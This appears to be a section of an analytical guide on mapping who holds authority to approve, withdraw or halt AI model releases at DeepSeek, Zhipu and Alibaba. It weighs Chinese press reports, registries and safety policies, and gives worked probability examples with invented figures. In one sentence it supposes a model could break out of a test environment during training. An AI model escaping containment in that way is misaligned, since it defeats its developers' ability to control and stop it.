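*Media Bias in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2018) measured how much space more than a hundred Chinese newspapers gave to propaganda, such as reports on political leaders, compared with commercial topics like sport and crime. Newspapers under lower-level governments were less biased towards propaganda than those under higher-level ones. This is a reason to prefer city papers for company news, though a paper with less propaganda isn't necessarily more accurate.

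*Who Captures the Power of the Pen?* (You, Zhang and Zhang, 2018) compared business coverage in state-controlled and market-oriented Chinese newspapers and found the market-oriented articles more critical, accurate, comprehensive and timely. Market-oriented newspapers still have ties to the state, because every Chinese newspaper needs an official sponsor.

Political timing affects coverage as well. In *Political Incentives to Suppress Negative Information* (2015), Piotroski, Wong and Zhang studied listed Chinese companies around national party congresses and the promotions of provincial politicians. They expected local politicians and companies to hold back bad news before these events and release it afterwards. Consistent with this, share prices crashed less often before the events and more often after them. Newspapers also published significantly fewer articles about the affected companies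 before the events.

These studies use data from before the current AI boom, and none is about safety decisions. Still, the last one suggests being especially careful with state media around a party congress. The next congress is due in autumn 2027, the year DeepSeek reportedly hopes to list its shares.

### The February 2025 symposium

On 17 February 2025, Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs in Beijing. Xinhua named six who spoke, including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree. Liang Wenfeng wasn't among the six, but footage from the state broadcaster CCTV showed him in the room. *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes invitations to high-level party meetings as part of the leadership's new confidence after DeepSeek-R1's success.

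The footage shows that Liang attended the meeting. It is reasonable to infer that senior officials can reach him easily, and that he would find it hard to refuse a request to hold back a model. That would give officials influence over someone who may hold halt authority, but the public record of the meeting does not show that they made such a request. Xi's published remarks dealt with the private economy, including fair competition and unpaid bills.

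A guest list is also a poor guide to who runs a company. Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma also attended, although he had left the company's board in 2020. His invitation was a political signal about private business and does not show that he decides when Qwen models are released.

### Named executives and committees

Chinese business outlets are fairly reliable on appointments. 刘 (Liu) reports, for example, that Yan Wentao (严文韬), a former partner at Hillhouse Ventures, became DeepSeek's chief financial officer in late September 2026. Such a report shows who holds a post, but not what powers come with it. A finance chief preparing a stock market listing may care a lot about release dates, but the report doesn't show that Yan has a say in deciding whether a model is safe.

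Coverage of the ethics committee describes what the committee can do but doesn't name its chair or any other member. An article would show who holds halt authority only if it connected a named person to a decision, for example by reporting that the chair had refused to approve a particular model.

### Signs of official approval

State media also report praise for companies. On 4 March 2025 Lou Qinjian, spokesman for the annual session of China's legislature, said breakthroughs by companies such as DeepSeek showed that an open and sharing approach was the right choice, according to China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025).

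Lou's remark suggests that officials were comfortable with DeepSeek's open releases up to that point. It may even make a later release harder to halt, because an executive who wants to publish a model can quote the praise to colleagues who object. But Lou was speaking about models that were already public, and general praise isn't approval to release any particular model.

Praise also needs to be read in context. Webster points out that Xi's line about open source in July 2026, which some observers took as conclusive, came from the first of four "views" in the speech, and that the second was about security. A reader who sees one line of a leader's speech in a news report should therefore find the full text.

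Some articles only look like official approval. On 4 December 2026, Sina Finance published a commentary on whether DeepSeek's new policy met China's regulatory requirements. The commentary described the policy as highly consistent with the direction of Chinese AI governance. According to a note at the end, an AI system generated the text from public information, and the text doesn't represent Sina's position. No official or reporter made the judgment, so it is not evidence of what regulators think.

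### One registry entry, many articles

Ten articles can all depend on one document. A reader can count a claim's independent sources by tracing each article back to whoever had direct access to the fact. The coverage of DeepSeek's share change in November 2026 is a good case to practice on.

Three news reports give the increase in registered capital as about 21.1 percent. National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), a newspaper under Chengdu's city media group, published a short item at 14:43 on 19 November that cited the Tianyancha app. Hangzhou's city news site carried 郑 (Zheng)'s article at 16:18, which cited Tianyancha and National Business Daily. 刘 (Liu)'s article for Yicai cited the rival app Qichacha.

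Since both apps copy the official registry, the three articles count as one source for the share change. Checking the second app would probably reveal a copying mistake in the first, but not a mistake in the registry entry.

Other claims in the same articles have different origins.

| Claim | Where the articles got it | Independent sources in these articles |
|---|---|---|
| A new partnership became a shareholder | The company registry, through two apps | One |
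| The round raised about 105.5 billion yuan | Earlier media reports | None; the earlier reports need tracing |
| The new investors have no votes | 郑 (Zheng) gives no source | None that a reader can check |
| DeepSeek hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing | An informed person who spoke to National Business Daily | One |

Only the last claim rests on a reporter's own interview. 郑 (Zheng) repeats it from National Business Daily, whose reporter confirmed the rumour with an unnamed person. Reuters had also reported that DeepSeek hired CITIC, so the claim may have two sources, unless the same person spoke to both newsrooms. Readers usually can't check that when the source is anonymous.

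刘 (Liu) separates these layers well, attributing the size of the round to other media rather than to the registry. Phrases such as 据媒体报道 ("according to media reports") and 记者获悉 ("the reporter has learned") help a reader do the same. The first points to someone else's article, while the second usually means the reporter has their own source.

The number of independent sources matters because repetition doesn't reduce the risk of error. If a source is wrong one time in five, ten articles that copy it are still wrong one time in five. Three sources with the same error rate would all be wrong less than 1 percent of the time if their errors were unrelated.

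### Comparing a report with the company's text

DeepSeek published its risk policy on the evening of 3 December 2026. Jiemian, which belongs to Shanghai's state-owned newspaper group, carried a short report at 21:37. 钛媒体 (TMTPost) followed a minute later and National Business Daily at 21:43. The three reports have the same headline and almost the same wording, and TMTPost credits a company announcement, so they count as a single source, DeepSeek.

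All three reports reproduce DeepSeek's reasons for writing the policy, its list of four risks, and its statement that the ethics committee oversees and implements the policy. They leave out the committee's power to approve or refuse the release of some models' weights. Someone who read only these reports would record the committee as a supervisor and miss the clearest written halt authority at any of the three companies.

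Haste explains this omission better than censorship does, since 刘 (Liu)'s longer article mentioned the approval power the next morning. After describing the committee, Liu adds that DeepSeek would hold back and adjust a model that fell short of its safety standards. This is a reasonable reading, but she introduces it with 也就是说 ("in other words"), which marks it as her explanation. A claim about who would order the adjustment needs support from the policy's wording.

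China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced an option under which it would not store business customers' inputs or its models' answers after processing a request. The article calls this one of the strictest such arrangements at a major Chinese developer, without attributing the comparison to anyone. It then quotes two officials from CAICT, the state research body that drafted the AIIA Commitments.

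Neither official's quotation mentions Zhipu. One official had "previously warned" about data leaks and the other spoke "at a separate conference", but the quotations make the article look like official approval of Zhipu's option. To check the company's promise, a reader would need the option's terms of service, especially any exceptions for security or legal requests.

Those exceptions protect privacy, but they could delay the feedback that someone with halt authority needs. A company often learns that a hosted model is dangerous by looking at how people use it. If Zhipu keeps no record of a customer's requests, it has less evidence for withdrawing the model, unless it detects misuse while each request is running.

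### When nobody reports a halt

State media might not report a halted release for ordinary reasons. The company has no product to announce, and people who know about the decision have little to gain from talking. Officials who asked for the halt may not want to publicize that a Chinese model was dangerous. A reporter who hears about the halt anyway might find nobody willing to confirm it.

Little may become public about developers' safety decisions, as one known case shows. DeepSeek reportedly completed an evaluation of frontier risks without publishing the results. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* attributes this to the *South China Morning Post*, which relied on unnamed people. Without those people, outsiders might never have learned of the evaluation. A decision to stop a model would probably be more sensitive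 than a decision to test one.

A lack of press reports is strong evidence that no release was halted only if the press reports most halts. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that it reports one in twenty. Then 95 percent of halts would go unreported, and there would almost never be a report when no halt had occurred. Finding no report would therefore multiply the odds that no halt occurred by only about 1.05.

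Four news searches in early December found no report of DeepSeek's policy from Xinhua, People's Daily, China Daily or Global Times. This lack of coverage does not establish that officials disliked the policy, even though it also disappeared from DeepSeek's website within a day. The searches covered only a few dozen results, and national editors may not have considered a company's internal rules important enough to report.

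A missed release date is a better lead than silence in the press. Zhipu told investors in June 2026 that it would publish GLM-5.2's weights. If the weights had never appeared, outsiders would have known that something had changed and could have asked Zhipu who made the decision.

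## Combining the sources into a map of authority

A shareholder list, a safety policy and a regulator's rules cover different parts of a release decision. Combining them in one table for each company shows which decisions have a known decision-maker. Each row is a person or body that might have a say. The columns are four decisions: approving a hosted release, approving an open-weight release, withdrawing a hosted model and stopping training. The table includes stopping training because a model can do harm before release, for example by breaking out of a test environment.

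### How to fill in the table

1. List the possible holders before reading the evidence. Otherwise the people in the news get rows and the party organisation doesn't.
2. Write each claim so that it names a holder, a power and a type of release. "The committee oversees safety" is too vague to enter. "The committee can refuse to publish the weights of an L2 model" is specific enough.
3. Trace the claim to the earliest record that a reader can check.
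4. Grade the claim. If it is inferred, write down the assumption it depends on.
5. Date the claim. A stated or inferred claim takes the date of its record, and an unknown takes the date of the last search.
6. Keep powers to appoint or dismiss people in a separate list.
7. Note what evidence would change the entry.

The third step can be difficult because accounts of the same policy may differ. 程 (Cheng) lists three conditions that DeepSeek sets for an L2 model: safeguards, testing without the service's protections, and the ethics committee's "explicit approval" (明确批准). Only the testing condition is limited to open-weight releases, so the committee might also have to approve hosted L2 models. But 刘 (Liu) and ChinaTechNews both describe the approval as a condition for publishing weights. Only the policy's wording can settle this. Until someone checks it, the table should record only that publishing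 an L2 model's weights requires the committee's approval, which all three accounts support.

The committee's power is "stated in a document" as of 3 December 2026, when DeepSeek published the policy. We can only infer that the rule was still in force two days later, but the inference is fairly safe because companies rarely repeal a policy so soon after publishing it.

### DeepSeek

In these tables, "stated" and "inferred" are short for "stated in a document" and "inferred from documents". Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

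| Possible holder | Approve a hosted release | Approve an open-weight release | Withdraw a hosted model | Stop training | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Unknown, 5 Dec | Can refuse L2 and L3 models. Stated, 3 Dec | Unknown, 5 Dec | Unknown, 5 Dec | Risk policy |
| Someone at DeepSeek, not identified | Must hold back a model with unacceptable risk. Stated, 3 Dec | Must hold back a model with unacceptable risk. Stated, 3 Dec | Can retire a model. Inferred, 10 Sept | Unknown, 5 Dec | Risk policy; DoNews for withdrawal |
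| Liang Wenfeng, founder | Unknown, 5 Dec | Unknown, 5 Dec | Unknown, 5 Dec | Unknown, 5 Dec | None for these decisions |
| Board of directors | Can instruct managers. Inferred, 5 Dec | Can instruct managers. Inferred, 5 Dec | Company Law |
| National AI fund | Veto unknown, 5 Dec | Veto unknown, 5 Dec | Veto unknown, 5 Dec | Veto unknown, 5 Dec | Company registry, which omits private agreements |
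| Party organisation | Unknown, 5 Dec | Unknown, 5 Dec | Unknown, 5 Dec | Unknown, 5 Dec | None found |
| Internet regulator (CAC) | Can withhold the filing that a public service in China needs. Stated, Aug 2023 | Probably has no formal power. Inferred, Aug 2023 | Can order a suspension in China. Stated, Aug 2023 | Probably has no formal power. Inferred, Aug 2023 | Interim Measures |

The committee's power over weights is the only power that a DeepSeek document gives to an identified body, and it covers one of the four decisions. In the Friday case, the committee could refuse to publish the weights if the model's hacking ability put it in L2 or L3. The table doesn't show that the committee could also keep the model out of DeepSeek's app.

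DeepSeek has committed not to go ahead with a release if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, as 程 (Cheng) reports, and the policy covers hosted services too, so somebody at the company can presumably stop a release. The second row records this power without naming who holds it. It also records that DeepSeek can withdraw a hosted model. When the company launched V4.1 Flash in September, it planned to phase out V4 Pro, according to DoNews. That was a routine replacement, and somebody else might make the decision in an emergency.

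Liang's row is blank even though he is probably the most powerful person at the company. The registry evidence about him belongs in the separate list of appointment powers. Based on that evidence, as of 17 November he could very probably replace the directors, and through them the managers and perhaps the committee's members. This assumes that he controls the partnership Ningbo Cheng'en, which is very likely, and that the directors or managers choose the committee, which is less certain.

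The committee can use its written power faster than Liang can use his inferred power. If they disagreed the day before a model upload, the committee could point to a rule, while Liang would need weeks to replace the board through a shareholder vote. Over a year, he could probably fill the committee with people who agreed with him, and members who expect that may never refuse a model he wants to publish. The committee could therefore have much less authority in practice than on paper, and Liang could have much more than a row of unknowns suggests.

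The CAC's powers over public services are better documented than any authority inside the company, and its local offices have used them. But officials' willingness to use these powers can change while the law stays the same. The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders favour growth when they feel technologically behind and tighten control when they feel strong. A claim about how the CAC will use its powers may therefore be out of date within months, even though an entry about the powers themselves could stay correct for years.

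The party organisation's entry is "unknown" in every column, and it would be wrong to replace that with either "none" or "final say". If a party organisation had a veto over releases, DeepSeek would have one more way to stop a model, and the committee could still refuse to publish weights. The committee's entry would be misleading only if the party organisation could order a launch over the committee's refusal. The useful evidence would therefore show whether it can order a launch, which a search for vetoes would miss.

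Nobody has a stated power to stop training. 程 (Cheng) describes safety measures during training, such as screening the data, but no rule for halting a run. 刘 (Liu) notes that OpenAI said in November that it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed its next training run to January. A similar statement from DeepSeek could partly fill this gap by showing that someone there could stop training, even if it didn't identify the person.

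### Zhipu and Alibaba

The regulator's powers are the same for all three companies, and the role of any party organisation is unknown at all three, so the shorter tables leave out both rows.

For Zhipu, the most useful sources are its sustainability report for 2025 and its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey.

| Possible holder at Zhipu | Approve a hosted release | Approve an open-weight release | Withdraw a hosted model | Stop training | Main source |
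|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Reviews models first: stated. Can refuse: inferred. 2025 report | Unknown, 5 Dec | Unknown, 5 Dec | Reviews development: stated. Can refuse: inferred. 2025 report | Sustainability report |
| Zhang Peng, chief executive | Can probably delay it. Inferred, June | Can probably delay it. Inferred, June | Can probably order it. Inferred, June | Company Law; stock exchange filings |
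| Incident commander | Unknown, 5 Dec | Unknown, 5 Dec | Post exists: stated. Can order a rollback: unknown. 2026 survey | Unknown, 5 Dec | Safety survey |

Of the two inferences about refusals by Zhipu's ethics committee, the one in the training column is stronger. Both rely on the 2023 ethics *Measures*, which let a committee refuse approval for research activities, and training a model is much closer to research than launching a chatbot is. DeepSeek's committee might have the same power over research, but its entry stays "unknown" because none of the accounts of DeepSeek's policy connects the committee to reviews of training.

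Alibaba's table depends mostly on press reports about who runs Qwen.

| Possible holder at Alibaba | Approve a hosted release | Approve an open-weight release | Withdraw a hosted model | Stop training | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddie Wu, group chief executive | Can tell the Qwen team to wait. Inferred, June | Can tell the Qwen team to wait. Inferred, June | Can probably order it. Inferred, June | Reports on Token Foundry |
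| Dayiheng Liu, head of Qwen | Can probably delay it. Inferred, Sept | Can probably delay it. Inferred, Sept | Unknown, 5 Dec | Can probably pause a run. Inferred, Sept | Reports on his appointment |
| Group security team | Unknown, 5 Dec | Unknown, 5 Dec | Unknown, 5 Dec | Unknown, 5 Dec | Safety index, which mentions the team |
| Technology ethics group | Unknown, 5 Dec | Unknown, 5 Dec | Unknown, 5 Dec | Unknown, 5 Dec | Company website, which mentions the group |

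Dayiheng Liu's power to withdraw a model is unknown because customers may get Qwen through Alibaba's cloud division, which he doesn't run.

The gaps differ by company because the companies have published different things. DeepSeek has described a safety committee's powers but disclosed little about its managers. Alibaba's managers are well known because the company reorganised Qwen in public, but its safety bodies have no known powers. Zhipu has described several procedures through its listing and survey answers, but not what happens when a review goes badly.

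So the number of blanks in the map is a poor measure of how safe a company is. Alibaba's security team may regularly stop models without anyone outside the company hearing of it, and DeepSeek's committee may never have met. The blanks are more useful as a list of questions for the companies. DeepSeek could say who appoints its committee, Zhipu could say whether a bad review blocks a launch, and Alibaba could say whether its security team can overrule Dayiheng Liu.

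### How much should new evidence change the map?

Some unknowns are important enough to assign a rough probability. One is whether DeepSeek's committee can overrule the founder, Liang, meaning that if he wants to release a model's weights and the committee refuses, they stay unpublished. All the numbers below are invented to show the method.

Suppose a reader gave this hypothesis a 30 percent chance before December 2026. DeepSeek then published its policy. If the committee can bind Liang, the chance that DeepSeek would publish such a policy might be 80 percent. If it can't, the chance might still be 60 percent, because the company had other reasons to publish: it was preparing to list its shares, and rival developers had begun to release safety documents. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

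(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 0.36

The policy raises the estimate only from 30 to 36 percent, because DeepSeek would probably have published it whether or not the committee had power. If a company with a powerless committee had only a 20 percent chance of publishing, the same policy would raise the estimate to 63 percent. Treating the policy as strong evidence therefore requires a reason to think that a founder who intended to ignore the committee would have kept the policy private.

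Now suppose a reliable record shows that Liang wanted to publish a model, the committee refused, and the weights stayed private. Such a record would be unlikely to surface in any given year, even if the committee can bind him. Say the chance is 10 percent if it can and 0.5 percent if it can't, which allows for mistakes in the record or a founder who gave way just once:

(0.36 × 0.10) ÷ (0.36 × 0.10 + 0.64 × 0.005) ≈ 0.92

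One documented refusal would be much stronger evidence than the policy that the committee can bind Liang, but only if the record shows that he disagreed. A committee with no power over him can still refuse models that he doesn't want to publish either. Suppose a record of a refusal, whether or not he disagreed, has a 20 percent chance of surfacing when the committee can bind him and a 10 percent chance when it can't. Finding one would then raise the estimated probability that the committee can bind him from 36 to just 53 percent.

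A year with no record of the committee overruling Liang would lower the estimate only slightly, from 36 to about 34 percent. Readers will disagree about all of these inputs, so it's worth trying several values. For instance, the 92 percent falls to 74 percent if the chance of a misleading record is 2 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

### Common errors

Five errors are common in working out who holds authority at these companies, and each leaves a sign that a reader can spot in the finished map.

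| Error | Symptom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treating ownership as daily control | An entry about releases cites only a shareholding | Liang owns about 67 percent of DeepSeek, so he approves every model |
| Treating a title as power | An entry cites a post but no rule or decision | Pei Tian is the legal representative, so she or he can stop a launch |
| Treating silence as absence | An entry reads "none" where a search found nothing | No article mentions a party branch at DeepSeek, so it has none |
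| Treating closed weights as a safety halt | An entry cites no test result or refusal | Qwen4-Max is closed, so Alibaba's safety team blocked it |
| Treating repeated reports as confirmation | An entry cites several articles with one origin | Five articles describe the committee's power, so five sources confirm it |

A developer's reasons for not publishing risk information can change over time. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, cites experts who think Chinese developers keep this information private to avoid damaging market confidence. In the same article, Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, contrasts them with American companies that publish risk assessments partly to help raise money. DeepSeek now has outside investors and plans to go public, so it may have more reason to publish than it had in 2025. If so, its silence about a future model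 would be somewhat more informative than silence about an old one.

Delays can be misread in the same way as closed weights. 宋思杭 (Song Sihang, 2026) notes in *压力给到梁文锋一边了* that DeepSeek had not released a new Pro flagship nearly seven months after V4. Song also describes heavy demand for DeepSeek's services and complaints about a shortage of computing power. Either could slow a flagship down, so the delay alone does not show that a safety team was holding one back.

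Counting repeated reports as separate evidence would inflate the estimate in the probability example. 程 (Cheng), 刘 (Liu), Yicai Global, ChinaTechNews and the AI-written commentary on Sina Finance all describe the committee's approval power, but all five accounts ultimately depend on DeepSeek's policy. Updating once for each article, using the same invented numbers, would raise the probability from 30 to 64 percent. The correct figure is still 36 percent, because DeepSeek published one policy.

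### Checking someone else's map

To test a map without repeating all the research, a reader usually only needs to ask the same four questions about its boldest claim, one ordinary entry and one blank entry.

- Does it have a date? On 26 August 东方财富网 correctly gave the registered capital of DeepSeek's main company as about 16.4 million yuan. By 17 November the figure was 19.9 million and the company had a new shareholder. An undated entry would have become wrong without anyone noticing.
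- Does it have a source that contains the claim? A link to an article about DeepSeek's ethics committee isn't enough if the article never mentions the power to refuse a release.
- Does it have the right grade? An entry marked "stated" should lead to a sentence that assigns the power. If the reader has to add an assumption, the grade should be "inferred".
- Is it open to correction? The author should be able to name evidence that would change the entry. For the committee's power over weights, that could be a new version of the policy, or proof that DeepSeek had published an L2 model without the committee's approval.

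Blanks need the same test, so an author who marks an entry "unknown" should be able to say where and when they looked. A blank in the party organisation's row means little if the author searched only in English, because most of the evidence would be in Chinese.

It also helps to ask for an earlier version of the map. An accurate map of DeepSeek would have shown a stated power for the ethics committee on 4 December 2026, but not two days earlier. If the author keeps old entries, readers can see which claims changed and what evidence changed them.
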